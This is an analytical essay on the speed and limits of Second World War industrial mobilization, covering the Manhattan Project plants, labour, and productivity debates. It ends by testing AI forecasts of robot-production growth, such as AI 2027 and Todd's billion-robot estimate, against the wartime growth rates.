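Oak Ridge's peak demand for electricity was around 300 megawatts, or about 1 per cent of the average of about 31,000 megawatts that American power stations produced in 1945. Gosling repeats a common claim that by the end of the war Oak Ridge used one seventh of all the electricity produced in the United States, which can't be right. A seventh would have been over 4,400 megawatts. The K-25 station had a capacity of 238 megawatts, so Oak Ridge would have needed about 18 more stations of that size.

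For the Hanford plant, the army looked for a site with cheap power and enough water to cool the reactors. Each reactor was designed to use 75,000 gallons of water a minute from the Columbia River. The Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams, which the government had begun in the 1930s, could supply the electricity, and their high-voltage lines already crossed the site.

A power cut could have been disastrous once the reactors were running. In September 1944 the War Production Board ordered the Bonneville Power Administration to supply Hanford before any other customer in an emergency, "regardless of contractual obligations". No emergency arose. The project was lucky that the government had already built dams for other reasons. It could take power from them and, apart from the K-25 station, did not have to wait for large new power plants.

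### Labour

The whole project's workforce peaked at about 129,000 people in June 1944, almost two thirds of them construction workers. DuPont hired about 94,000 people to build Hanford, although it never employed more than about 45,000 at once. According to the Manhattan District, recruiters went as far as Alaska and Canada.

The site was still short of workers, and many recruits left once they saw the tents and barracks and how little there was to do. Better pay, services and recreation substantially reduced turnover in the second half of 1943.

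Oak Ridge had to grow much faster than its planners expected. In early 1943 they designed a town for about 13,000 people. By September 1945 it had 75,000, many of them in trailers, huts and dormitories. At one point another 15,000 people lived in a camp beside the K-25 plant, and half of the plant's construction workers still had to commute. Housing always lagged behind demand, but the army could build it on its own land without the local opposition that had delayed homes at Willow Run.

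Without a law like Britain's, officials used indirect pressure. Government employment offices sent suitable applicants to the project before offering them other work. A worker who left without permission could, in theory, be kept out of other jobs for 60 days.

These methods did not produce enough electricians. The Manhattan District's history of personnel describes the Brown-Patterson plan, named after the head of the electricians' union and the under secretary of war, under which other employers lent the project their electricians for 90 days. For machinists and toolmakers, officials went further and made companies release workers over their protests, even when those companies were doing urgent war work. In August 1944 the War Production Board also ordered the engineering company Allis-Chalmers to move about 300 machinists from its main factory to the plant making pumps for K-25.

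Operating the plants required fewer skilled people than building them. At Y-12, young women who had recently left high school each watched two control panels without knowing what the machines made. This was an extreme case of labour dilution, because the operators could do the job well without understanding the process. Scientists were harder to replace, so when some demanded salaries that the army thought unjustified, it paid them.

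### The magnets at Y-12

Y-12 turned uranium into beams of charged atoms and bent them with a magnetic field inside vacuum tanks. The lighter uranium-235 atoms followed a slightly tighter curve, so a collector could catch them separately. Engineers arranged 96 tanks and their magnets in an oval called a racetrack. A second set of smaller tanks enriched the product further.

In January 1943 Groves told the contractors to have the first racetrack running by 1 July. Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had invented the method, was still changing the design. Builders broke ground in February and soon needed drawings faster than the engineers could make them.

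The first racetrack started in the autumn and failed almost at once. The magnets pulled the heavy tanks out of line, welds broke, and vacuum seals leaked. Worst of all, rust and dirt in the cooling oil caused short circuits in the magnet coils. On 15 December Groves shut the racetrack down and sent the coils back to their manufacturer for cleaning. The second racetrack started in January 1944 but also kept breaking down. The first four racetracks did not run together until April, four months late.

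Extra money could buy more racetracks, but nobody could discover the dirty oil without running a full-sized magnet. In July 1943 the scientists at Los Alamos warned that a bomb might need three times as much material as they had thought, and Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12 before any of it worked.

### The barrier at K-25

K-25 pumped a uranium gas through a thin metal barrier full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and move slightly faster, so a few more of them pass through. The two kinds of molecule weigh 349 and 352 units, and their speeds differ by the square root of the ratio:

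√(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

Each pass can therefore raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 per cent. Going from natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 means multiplying that ratio by about 1,250. Even with perfect barriers, the number of passes would be

ln 1,250 / ln 1.0043 ≈ 1,660

Real barriers work less well than ideal ones, and K-25 ended up with almost 3,000 stages. The stages needed an enormous area of metal barrier with tiny, even holes throughout, and the metal had to resist a very corrosive gas.

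Nobody knew how to make such a barrier when Roosevelt approved the plant in December 1942. Nickel was the best candidate, but researchers could not make nickel barriers of the right quality in large quantities. In late summer 1943 planners removed the most troublesome upper part of K-25 and decided that Y-12 would finish enriching its product. In January 1944 Groves switched to a newer type of barrier, although a factory in Illinois was already being equipped for the old one, so workers had to strip out the factory's machinery and start again.

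By the summer of 1944 even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it. K-25's building was going up and its power station was nearly complete, but the plant had no usable barrier in the quantity it needed. Money let Groves pay for rival barriers and discard a factory's equipment, which probably saved time, but he could not order a barrier before researchers had found one that worked. The first uranium gas entered the plant in January 1945, 25 months after approval.

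### A plant in about three months

S-50 was built so quickly because the research was already done and the power station was available. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the navy, had developed a method that separated uranium in tall columns, each with a hot inner pipe and a cold outer one. The project's leaders had looked at it in 1942 and thought it would take too long. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, suggested that Groves reconsider it.

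The columns needed large amounts of steam, which the K-25 power station could provide while K-25 stood idle. In late June Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 2,142 columns, copied from the 100 in Abelson's navy plant. The first columns ran in September, but many leaked, and the plant as a whole did not work properly until early 1945.

The S-50 plant raised the uranium-235 content of uranium only from 0.7 to about 0.85 per cent, but that gave the next plant about a fifth more uranium-235 in every pound. S-50 could not have made bomb material on its own. It was useful because Groves had stopped looking for a single best method. By the spring of 1945, S-50 was feeding K-25, which was feeding Y-12.

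### The reactor that stopped itself

DuPont had taken on the plutonium work reluctantly. In November 1942 it advised Groves that mass production was possible by 1945 at the earliest, and unlikely even then. The following month, in Chicago, the physicist Enrico Fermi achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. It ran at half a watt, while the reactors at Hanford were to run at 250 million watts.

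The first Hanford reactor started on the night of 26 September 1944. Its power began to fall after a few hours, and by the next evening it had stopped. It then recovered by itself, ran for a while and faded again. The physicists worked out that the reaction was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons, and that enough of it had built up to stop the reaction. The gas has a half-life of about nine hours, so the reactor recovered as the gas decayed.

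The solution was to load more uranium, which was possible because DuPont had ignored advice to keep the design simple. The Chicago scientists had wanted about 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont's engineers, who were used to chemical plants that performed worse than expected, had filled out the corners of the block to make 2,004. The scientists had thought this a waste of time and money. With uranium in the extra tubes, the reactor had enough neutrons to overcome the xenon and reach full power.

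Builders had needed more than six months to assemble the first reactor's shield, graphite core and piping. Rebuilding it with more tubes would probably have taken at least as long, and the other two reactors had the same design. A delay of that length would have pushed the first plutonium from February 1945 to the late summer. The spare tubes cost little and protected against a problem that nobody had specifically predicted. Luck also played a part, because the 500 spares would not have been enough if the xenon had absorbed a good deal more neutrons.

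### Building before the research was finished

Groves told the Chicago scientists in October 1942 that a wrong decision was better than none. He said that if they could not choose one design, they should pursue several, because time mattered more than money. In November he and the other leaders decided to skip pilot plants, the small working versions that companies normally build first. Gosling calls this "violating all manufacturing practices".

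Hanford's chemical plants show how a pilot stage could help. They had to extract small amounts of plutonium from intensely radioactive uranium, and DuPont built a pilot version at Oak Ridge, beside a small air-cooled reactor. Work there began in February 1943, and the reactor started that November. Tests in the pilot plant showed that the chemical chosen for one of the last steps worked poorly, in time for DuPont to replace it in the Hanford design. The small reactor also supplied the plutonium samples that led Los Alamos to change its bomb design in the summer of 1944, but it ran at too low a power for the effect of xenon to stand out.

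Y-12 had no pilot plant, so its faults emerged in the production plant, where magnet problems caused a four-month delay. If a pilot plant had taken nine months, as the small reactor did, waiting for it would have delayed Y-12 longer than the magnets did. The comparison is rough, since engineers could have prepared the site and ordered materials while the pilot plant was running, but it suggests that skipping the pilot plant saved some time, though less than nine months.

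Pursuing several methods was a separate decision, and it raised the chance that at least one would work in time. Suppose that each of three methods has an even chance of working in time, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight, so building all three raises the chance of success from 50 to 87.5 per cent, at about three times the cost of building one.

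The real methods were less independent than those in the example. They competed for the same machinists, electronic parts and managers, and K-25's troubles put more pressure on Y-12. But the example also counts a partial success as a failure. In practice, the three uranium plants could together do the job that none could do quickly enough alone.

Y-12 and S-50 together cost about $490 million, a quarter of the project's total cost. In September 1945, weeks after the war ended, the army closed S-50 and the first stage of Y-12 because K-25 could do their work more cheaply. The planners could have saved most of the $490 million if they had known in 1942 that K-25 would work and had been willing to wait. But K-25 could not have produced the uranium for a bomb by August 1945 without Y-12.

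In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime research, reported that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, about two weeks after that period ended. His forecast for the whole project was much more accurate than the forecasts for its parts, since nearly every plant was late or had to change its purpose. Having several methods helped keep the project close to his date.

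### A small share of the economy

At its peak the project took about 0.4 per cent of American national output, a little under $1 billion a year. The war as a whole took 42 per cent, so the project accounted for about 1 per cent of war spending.

The Manhattan Project made heavy demands on particular suppliers. It took almost all the output of some factories and borrowed electricians and machinists from companies that badly needed them. Those companies and the programmes they served could usually absorb the loss. The 300 machinists who moved to work on the K-25 pumps were very important to K-25 but were a tiny share of a national workforce of tens of millions.

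Similarly, the AAA rating moved an order to the front of the queue only because most other orders had lower ratings. American munitions output in 1944 was worth about 50 times what the project spent in a year. If all of it had been rated AAA, the rating would have done as little to speed up an order as the A-1 rating did in 1941.

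## What the wartime cases have in common and where they differ

The atomic project could get priority for metal, tools and workers because it was small. Most of the larger programmes had to compete with each other for these, yet several of them produced their first output about as quickly. The table sets out the main cases, with the dates for army ammunition taken from Hacker.

| Programme | Money or first large order | Government had its main legal powers | First output | Peak or planned rate | What limited output last |
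|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British aircraft and engines | May 1936 | May 1940 | November 1937 (engines) | March 1944 | Labour |
| US army ammunition | June 1940 | March 1942 | By the end of 1941 | Autumn 1943 | Plants for heavy shells |
| B-17 at Seattle | July 1940 | March 1942 | September 1941 | March 1944 | Unclear, because the plant switched to the B-29 |
| Liberty ships | January 1941 | March 1942 | December 1941 | May 1943 | Steel |
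| Willow Run | February 1941 | March 1942 | September 1942 | Spring or summer 1944 | Workers and design changes |
| Synthetic rubber | January 1942 | March 1942 | February 1943 (first large butadiene plant) | 1945 | Labour and materials for processing the rubber |
| Uranium at Oak Ridge | December 1942 | September 1942 | February 1944 | July 1945 (enough for a bomb) | Unsolved technical problems |

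Excluding ammunition, which has no exact date, the time from funding to first output ranged from just under 12 months for the Liberty ship to almost 19 for Willow Run, a narrow range for products as different as cargo ships and enriched uranium. The wait was longer where the production process was still being developed. Plutonium took 26 months to reach Los Alamos, and K-25 took over two years to produce anything useful.

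The time to peak output varied much more, from 28 months for the Liberty ship to 44 for the B-17. Britain's aircraft industry took almost eight years, but it expanded in several rounds, and the early ones were small. Hacker says American munitions output took more than two and a half years to peak, but by his own dates, June 1940 to autumn 1943, it took more than three.

Boeing delivered its first B-17s, and Baltimore its first Liberty ship, before Congress passed the Second War Powers Act. Production could therefore start without full legal authority. That authority may have mattered more for the growth that followed, but it came within months of Pearl Harbor and a surge in new orders, so their effects cannot be separated by date.

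### How long each friction lasted

Once the government decided to act, it usually overcame financial, land and legal obstacles within months. The dispute over aircraft profits and taxes lasted from late June to early October 1940. A law of July 1940 let the armed services pay up to 30 per cent of a contract in advance, and officials began to negotiate directly with companies instead of asking for competing bids. The army got possession of the land at Oak Ridge one day after going to court.

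Government decisions could take much longer. Jesse Jones delayed the rubber plants for more than a year, and the first family apartments at Willow Run opened 21 months after Roosevelt approved a survey for them.

Plant, tools and metal took longer because someone had to make them. The simplest factories went up quickly, and Hacker gives an average of nine months for a shell-filling plant. A new aircraft plant took 18 months to deliver its first acceptable plane and 31 to reach full operation. Machine tools were scarce until late 1942, and steel, copper and aluminium until about mid-1943. These shortages lasted 12 to 18 months counting from Pearl Harbor, or two to three years counting from the large orders of summer 1940.

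No country eliminated its labour shortage. Factories simplified jobs to make better use of beginners, and Britain used manpower budgets to allocate the workers it had. The United States started with far more people to spare, but it also ran short. Industry and the army were still competing for men in 1945, and by May of that year the army had sent every combat unit overseas and had no ground forces in reserve.

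Technical problems took an unpredictable amount of time to solve. A usable barrier for K-25 might have taken three months or three more years, and neither money nor legal power could determine which.

### The case for demand and public money

People disagree about what this record proves. The most favourable reading is that an economy can produce far more than it normally does if the government buys enough. American output grew by nearly 80 per cent between 1939 and 1944, which Mason and Bossie (2020), in *Public Spending as an Engine of Growth and Equality*, credit to a combination of demand, public investment and central coordination. They use a rough breakdown by the economic historian Hugh Rockoff, which attributes 20 percentage points of the growth to more workers, 20 to longer hours, 10 to people moving into more productive work, 10 to more capital and 20 to higher productivity.

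They also argue that the war took little from civilian consumption. Civilian output fell by about 10 per cent of prewar national output, but almost all of the fall was in investment and non-military government work. Some war plants were also useful afterwards. In 1947, plants the government had built for the war produced about half of the country's aluminium.

The productivity part of this argument is the weakest, because it depends on how much of the apparent growth was inflation. In Rockoff's breakdown, the extra workers, hours and capital, together with the move to better jobs, account for 60 percentage points of growth. Gropman puts the total growth in American output over the same five years at only 52 per cent. If Gropman's figure is right, none of the growth is left for productivity to explain.

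Some of Mason and Bossie's examples from individual industries are stronger. Aircraft makers, for example, used 3.2 hours of labour per pound of airframe in 1942 and 0.47 in 1945. Their Willow Run example is less convincing because Ford had moved much of the work to other factories. Their case for coordination is also hard to test, since munitions output was already close to its peak when the Controlled Materials Plan became compulsory.

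### Field's case that productivity fell

Alexander Field, who blamed much of the rubber programme's delay on the choice of oil over alcohol, thinks the production miracle is largely a myth. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 1.4 per cent a year over those seven years, and by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944. At that faster rate, productivity would have been about 10 per cent lower at the height of the war in 1944 than in 1941.

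The figure for 1941–48 is more reliable than the one for the shorter period, because the economy was mostly civilian in both 1941 and 1948. Field (2025) points out in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that barely 5 per cent of the defence spending of 1940–45 had occurred by December 1941. He compares the fall after 1941 with growth of 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941.

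His method gives labour a weight of 0.7 and capital a weight of 0.3, so that

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, estimated that between 1941 and 1948 manufacturing output grew by 1.98 per cent a year and labour by 1.94 per cent. His later estimate for capital is 6.75 per cent. Together these give

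1.98 − 0.7 × 1.94 − 0.3 × 6.75 ≈ −1.40

In 2018 Field had counted only privately owned capital, which grew by 3.90 per cent a year, and found that productivity fell by 0.55 per cent a year. The whole difference between that and his later estimate comes from adding government-owned plants. He subtracts the plants the government had retired, but he has to assume that the rest were as fully used as before. If some stood half empty in 1948, measured productivity would fall even if the busy factories were as efficient as ever. The size of the decline is therefore open to argument. It is harder to argue that productivity rose, because output per hour, which is measured without capital, grew by only 0.04 per cent a year.

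The estimates for the war years are less certain. About 40 per cent of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, which had no ordinary market price. Field adjusts for inflation using consumer prices, an odd choice for munitions, but the alternatives have problems too. Government statisticians at the time assumed that munitions prices had not changed. More than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production for 1944 came from hours worked multiplied by optimistic guesses about productivity, so using the index to show that productivity rose is partly circular.

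Evidence from other military build-ups gives Field some support. An official study found that American factory workers produced less per hour in 1919 than in 1914. Later research found that productivity initially fell after the build-ups for the Korean and Vietnam wars and under Reagan.

The economist Robert Gordon still disagrees, arguing that the war taught manufacturers efficient methods, which they kept because people do not forget what they have learned. Field replies that most of the learning applied to particular products, nearly all of which factories stopped making in 1945. They also disagree partly because they measure different things. In Field's 2018 figures, productivity in private business outside farming rose by 1.29 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, even though it fell in manufacturing. Most of the gains came from shops, railways and power companies, which had received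 little new capital during the war.

Rockoff, whose earlier breakdown showed productivity rising, now calls Field's book "persuasively argued". In *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, Rockoff (2025) concludes hopefully from it that if the United States armed itself through hard work and a lot of money rather than a miracle, it could do something similar again.

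Low productivity indicates waste, but a wasteful programme can still be fast. American munitions output rose more than ninefold between 1941 and 1944, so even a 10 per cent fall in productivity would have mattered little to a government in a hurry. But if the growth came from adding workers, hours and factories, repeating it would require a similar supply of workers and factories.

### Why productivity could fall while aircraft became cheaper

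Field's estimates seem to conflict with the labour records from aircraft plants and shipyards, where hours per unit fell sharply. He accepts those records but argues that the conflict arises because they track one product at a time, while the products being made kept changing during the war.

Suppose a factory builds a bomber that takes 40,000 hours of labour at first and 15,000 by the end of the run. The factory then switches to a larger bomber, which starts at 90,000 hours and falls to 45,000. Labour per aircraft falls quickly in both runs, but whether the factory is more productive at the end of the second run than at the end of the first depends on how many of the old bombers the new one is worth. If it is worth three, productivity is unchanged. If it is worth two, the factory needs 22,500 hours to produce the equivalent of one old bomber, so its productivity has fallen by a third.

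Field's example is the change from the B-24 to the B-29. The B-29 cost about three times as much on average, but it flew further, carried more and had a pressurised cabin. Whether heavy bomber production became more efficient or less depends on whether a B-29 was worth three B-24s, and nobody can say for certain that it was.

The example also leaves out the changeover between products, when a factory employs people but delivers almost nothing. Ford's change from the Model T to the Model A cut its output from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927. Much of American industry went through a similar changeover all at once in 1942. In passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), Field says that productivity dropped sharply that year, partly recovered in 1943 as workers gained experience, and fell again in 1944 with another round of new products.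 Shortages and hoarding made the losses worse, and *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* lists the loss of natural rubber as a further cause.

Aircraft and ships were also a minority of manufacturing, even at their peak. Transport equipment other than cars, the category that includes them, rose from 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 per cent in 1944. Much of the remaining output, roughly four fifths of the total, came from industries that had trouble getting materials and keeping workers. Ilzetzki's finding that demand made aircraft plants more productive is compatible with all this, because he compared those plants only with each other.

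Field's explanation gives a convincing reason to distrust learning curves as a guide to the whole economy. It does not prove that wartime productivity fell by as much as he estimates, because the size of the fall still depends on how much weapons such as the B-29 were worth.

### The slack of 1940

The United States began mobilizing with many idle workers and factories. When Germany invaded France in May 1940, 10.9 per cent of the American workforce was unemployed. By August 1945 the rate was 1.5 per cent. Hacker quotes the historian Arthur Herman, who says that shortly before the war American steel mills were producing less than half as much as in 1929.

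The unemployment rate understates how many people were available. By Mason and Bossie's count, the armed forces, war factories and civilian government took on about 13 million more people during the war. About five million had been unemployed, and another eight million, many of them women, had not been in the labour force. Fewer than a million left farming.

About 10 million of the 13 million went into the armed forces. Slack in the labor market therefore supplied workers for the new factories and also let the country raise a huge army without emptying the existing ones, which a country at full employment could not have done.

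Idle plant explains less of the growth. Manufacturing output doubled between 1938 and 1941, so much of the idle plant was already back in use by Pearl Harbor, although five million people were still unemployed. Munitions output grew fastest in 1942, when the government was getting factory space mainly by stopping civilian production and opening the plants it had ordered in 1940 and 1941.

Slack also inflates the percentages, because growth from a depressed starting point is partly recovery. According to Hacker, Gropman compared the wartime rise in industrial output with the peacetime expansion of 1921–25 and found them similar. Weapons production grew far faster than industrial output as a whole, because it started from almost nothing and took resources from other goods.

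### Preparation before the orders

American planners had been preparing since the 1920s. A 1920 law required the War Department to plan for industrial mobilization, and the department produced formal plans in 1930, 1933, 1936 and 1939. Its officers visited factories, recorded their equipment and agreed with the owners what each factory would make in a war. They also wrote detailed plans for buying the items they expected to be hardest to get, a list that eventually reached about 1,200.

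From 1938 Congress paid for "educational orders", small purchases that let a company practise making a weapon and acquire some of the tools. Almost 300 companies benefited. Winchester thought its order for the M1 rifle had saved a year in expanding production. Army officials believed their studies of how factories would make particular weapons had saved at least three months.

These estimates came from people with an interest in the scheme, and there was no similar factory without an order to use as a comparison. Hacker also notes that over 90 per cent of wartime ordnance contracts went to companies the army had surveyed. This is weak evidence that the surveys helped, because the army had surveyed the companies most likely to get contracts.

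Other parts of the planning were poor. The planners assumed that mobilization would begin on a single day, with the military in control of the economy, but Roosevelt wanted neither. They largely ignored the needs of allies. They also estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper over two years, when the true figure was almost 10 million tons. The surveys and trial orders probably saved time on particular weapons, but the plans did little to prevent the metal shortages.

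Construction in 1940 and 1941 mattered more than the paper plans. The army had started 22 ammunition plants by the end of 1940, and the War Department had completed 57 per cent of its new plant construction by Pearl Harbor. Hacker (2025) finds in *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back on its Feet* that even with this early start, many items took two to three years to reach full production.

### Failed plants and cancelled programmes

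People who cite the wartime record usually choose Liberty ships or Willow Run. They seldom mention Andrew Higgins's cancelled shipyard or his aircraft plant, which delivered only two planes.

Looking only at the fastest projects can distort an estimate of how long it takes to build capacity. Suppose a government orders ten factories. Four start production after 12 months, four start after 24 months, and the government cancels the other two. A writer who remembers only the fastest four will conclude that a factory takes a year. The eight finished factories took 18 months on average, and someone ordering a new one would also have to allow for a one in five chance of cancellation.

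Hacker's account of ammunition includes less famous kinds of failure. Some plants ran well below capacity early in the war because they could not get copper. Others had to cut production within months of opening because the army was using less of their type of ammunition than it had expected. American factories made 21 million tons of ammunition, but only half of it went overseas. Soldiers fired less than a quarter of that half in combat, so at least seven eighths of the total was never used against an enemy. Some of this was a sensible reserve, since running out of shells is much worse than having too many. But heavy artillery ammunition was short in Europe in late 1944 while small arms ammunition was piling up, so factories had also made a lot of the wrong kinds.

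Selection distorts national figures less. Goldsmith's estimates of munitions output include whatever the unsuccessful plants produced, and the official average for new aircraft plants includes slow projects as well as fast ones. Figures like these are a good starting point for forecasters who want a typical lead time, but they still have to allow for waste, because the output estimates include ammunition nobody needed.

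### Why the pace was not a maximum

Because of slack, preparation and selection, the wartime record shows faster mobilization than a similar effort would achieve without them. But there are good reasons to think Britain and the United States could have mobilized faster than they did.

Gropman argues that America could have produced more munitions sooner, which might have shortened the war. He blames disputes between agencies, poor labour relations and domestic politics. Hacker quotes the army's acting chief of ordnance, who complained that requirements for most items had changed at least seven times in 15 months. Britain made comparable mistakes, such as paying for tools to build the obsolete Battle bomber.

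The United States could also have moved more workers and materials into weapons production by imposing more hardship on civilians. According to Rockoff, Americans consumed more in every year of the war than in 1940, although rationing and price controls make the figures uncertain.

The slow American start was partly deliberate. In 1940 and 1941 the army spent heavily on new ammunition plants instead of putting more of the money into raising output at existing ones. Critics in Congress objected because the new plants used up materials and produced nothing at first. Germany made the opposite choice and got more weapons early, but had less capacity later. American production might therefore have begun sooner if the government had accepted a lower peak.

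Field doubts that the United States could have mobilized much faster in 1942 and 1943, and notes that the effort peaked in November 1943, well before the invasion of France. Hacker finds that officials soon reached the limit of how fast they could move tools, build plants and train staff. Both points are consistent with Gropman's, because the clearest avoidable delays came before Pearl Harbor, when the country was at peace and many voters wanted to keep it out of the war.

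If the official estimate of the building time was right, Jones's refusal in November 1940 delayed the rubber programme by about nine months. The actual delay may have been shorter, because without the refusal the builders would have needed machine tools and valves in 1941, when aircraft factories and shipyards were already short of them.

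## How AI forecasts use the wartime record

An AI system can design a machine, but it needs people or robots to build one. Forecasts of how soon advanced AI would transform the economy therefore depend partly on how quickly factories could start making robots in large numbers. People who expect this to happen fast often cite the industrial mobilization of the Second World War.

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. In December 2027, a fictional American company develops superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every mental task. In one of the two endings, the United States and China then set up special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive most rules. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month.

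Kokotajlo and his co-authors cite the war in a box about how fast such a robot economy could double in size. They note that the United States and many other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks, moved raw materials from consumer to military products and rerouted transport to match. They imagine "something similar, except faster because superintelligences are directing and managing the whole process". In their scenario, converted factories make robots, which help build better factories, and the cycle repeats until the robot economy is as large as the human one.

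The passage uses the war mainly as proof that a country can convert its industry at all, and gives no wartime dates or growth rates. Its reference point for a doubling time of about a year is a modern car factory, which makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

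### Three years for Ford, one for superintelligence

The wartime dates come from Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for general readers. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), he points to Ford's Willow Run plant, which was making a bomber an hour three years after the government's request. He attributes that speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories.

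Alexander argues that superintelligent AI would have all of these. Investors would supply the money. Governments would help because they would fear falling behind China and the AI would be good at persuasion. The factories would be easy to buy, since OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined. It would have no shortage of talent. If officials in the 1940s could mobilize industry in three years, the argument goes, superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander says he is sceptical of this last step but can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

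Three years is about right for Willow Run, which wasn't unusually quick, since the average new American aircraft plant reached full operation in 31 months. But Ford built the plant on farmland with new tools, so buying a car company would be useful more for its managers, engineers and suppliers than for its machines.

The case that AI would speed things up is strongest where wartime managers struggled. Ford, for example, had to redraw the whole bomber and scrap many of its tools, partly because the original drawings were full of errors. A very capable AI could presumably have found those errors much sooner. The aircraft industry was also short of experienced managers, and AI could do their work too. It would have been less help with late deliveries of machine tools, or with local politicians who didn't want thousands of union members living nearby.

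One year is also very short by wartime standards. Willow Run took almost 19 months to produce its first bomber. The Liberty programme, the fastest of the large ones, took just under a year to deliver its first ship and 28 months to reach peak production. Superintelligent planners would have to reach full production in about the time the Liberty programme took to deliver its first ship.

Modern factories give Alexander's argument more support. According to Denain and Rivière, Tesla's Shanghai plant went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months, and Ford converted a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Both companies already knew how to make cars. These examples make it believable that a robot with a finished design could go into production in a year, but they don't show that a new industry could reach its peak that quickly.

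Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that with AI directing human workers, individuals could become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Office workers moving into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains give a roughly tenfold rise in physical output before robots do any of the work.

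Productivity varied enough among wartime yards and factories to make large gains from better management plausible. One Liberty yard took about five times as long per ship as another that used the same drawings, but some of that gap came from equipment and practice, which advice alone could not have supplied. Frequent product changes also disrupted production during the war, and Field attributes much of the fall in manufacturing productivity to them. The robot economy in *AI 2027* would change products constantly, because each generation of factories builds a more advanced generation. AI might handle the changeovers better than people did, but the wartime record gives no reason to assume they would cause little disruption.

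### A billion robots from car factories

Alexander refers readers to Todd for the number of robots. Todd bases his estimate on car production. Manufacturers make about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. That weight would make 1.7 billion humanoid robots at about 80 kilograms each. Todd assumes that the factories would be half as efficient at making robots, and estimates that they could be making about a billion a year "perhaps in under 5 years".

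A product's weight is a poor guide to how much work it takes to make. Before the war, an aircraft cost 30 to 40 times as much per pound as a car, according to Brian Potter's *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024). Todd expects a robot to cost about $10,000 once production has grown a thousandfold, roughly what he thinks a car costs to make. The robot would then cost almost 19 times as much per kilogram as the car.

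The price could fall further. Todd assumes that every doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, as happened with solar panels. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) extends this curve to a billion robots a year, which gives a fall of about 97.5 per cent and would bring today's $100,000 robot down to $2,500. At that price, about 360 million robots would be worth as much as all the cars made in a year.

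An estimate based on floor space is lower. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, compared with about 0.1 cars for a car factory. At those rates, converting every car factory in the world would produce around 80 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's billion. They based the robot figure largely on one American factory's production target, which they cut by 40 per cent because they thought it optimistic. Better-designed factories might make several times as many robots per square foot, but they would need to make twelve times as many to reach a billion.

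A reader of Todd's post raised a different objection, that the final factory rarely limits production. Car plants depend on several layers of suppliers in the surrounding region, and the reader thought precise robot joints would take 20 years to go from laboratory to mass production. Todd had already said that a component, such as a sensor, might become the limit. He also wrote that growth would probably take much longer without the car factories.

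### Tenfold growth every year

The time needed can be checked without knowing anything about factories. Going from Todd's starting figure of 10,000 robots a year to a billion is a 100,000-fold rise. In five years that requires tenfold growth every year. At an annual multiplier of *m*, the number of years needed is

ln 100,000 / ln *m*

American aircraft output by weight rose 64-fold from 1939 to 1944, an average of 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold rise would take almost 14 years.

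Counting aircraft instead of weighing them changes the answer only a little. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944. The table applies several growth rates to a starting point of 10,000 robots a year.

| Growth rate | Annual multiplier | Years to reach a billion a year | Robots a year after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for Todd's estimate | 10 | 5 | 1 billion |
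| US aircraft by weight, 1939–44 | 2.3 | 14 | 640,000 |
| US aircraft by number, 1939–44 | 2.5 | 12 | 1 million |
| US aircraft by weight, best single year (1941) | 3.7 | 9 | 7 million |
| US heavy bombers by number, 1940–44 | 4.0 | 8 | 11 million |

Kokotajlo suggested the tenfold rate in a reply to Todd. He was guessing how fast production of humanoid robots would grow if people ran the expansion without advanced AI but treated the robots as the key to winning a war. After a quick look at the data, he thought combat aircraft production had grown tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled every year. He concluded that robot output might grow tenfold a year for a couple of years, and so go from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

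He described the war as two years of tenfold growth followed by three of doubling, which would take 10,000 robots to 8 million rather than to that total. Todd replied that tenfold growth every year for five years sounded like a lot, and that the wartime programmes hadn't quite achieved it.

Output of some single products grew tenfold or more in a year, but only for a while. Fandom's military history wiki lists 4 very heavy bombers in 1942, 91 in 1943 and 1,147 in 1944, so output grew about 23-fold and then 13-fold. Its total for 1945 is 2,498. Even if that covers only the months to August, as the official totals do, the annual rate grew only about threefold. Synthetic rubber output also grew tenfold in one year, after which its growth slowed sharply.

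Humanoid robots are a tiny industry, so single wartime products such as the B-29 are the fairer comparison for the first year or two. B-29 production could grow so quickly because it was a small part of a huge aircraft programme and could take factories and workers from other models. A billion robots would weigh 80 million tonnes, more than half as much as all the cars made in a year. An industry that size cannot grow mainly by taking resources from a larger one, so the growth rate for aircraft as a whole is a better guide to the later years.

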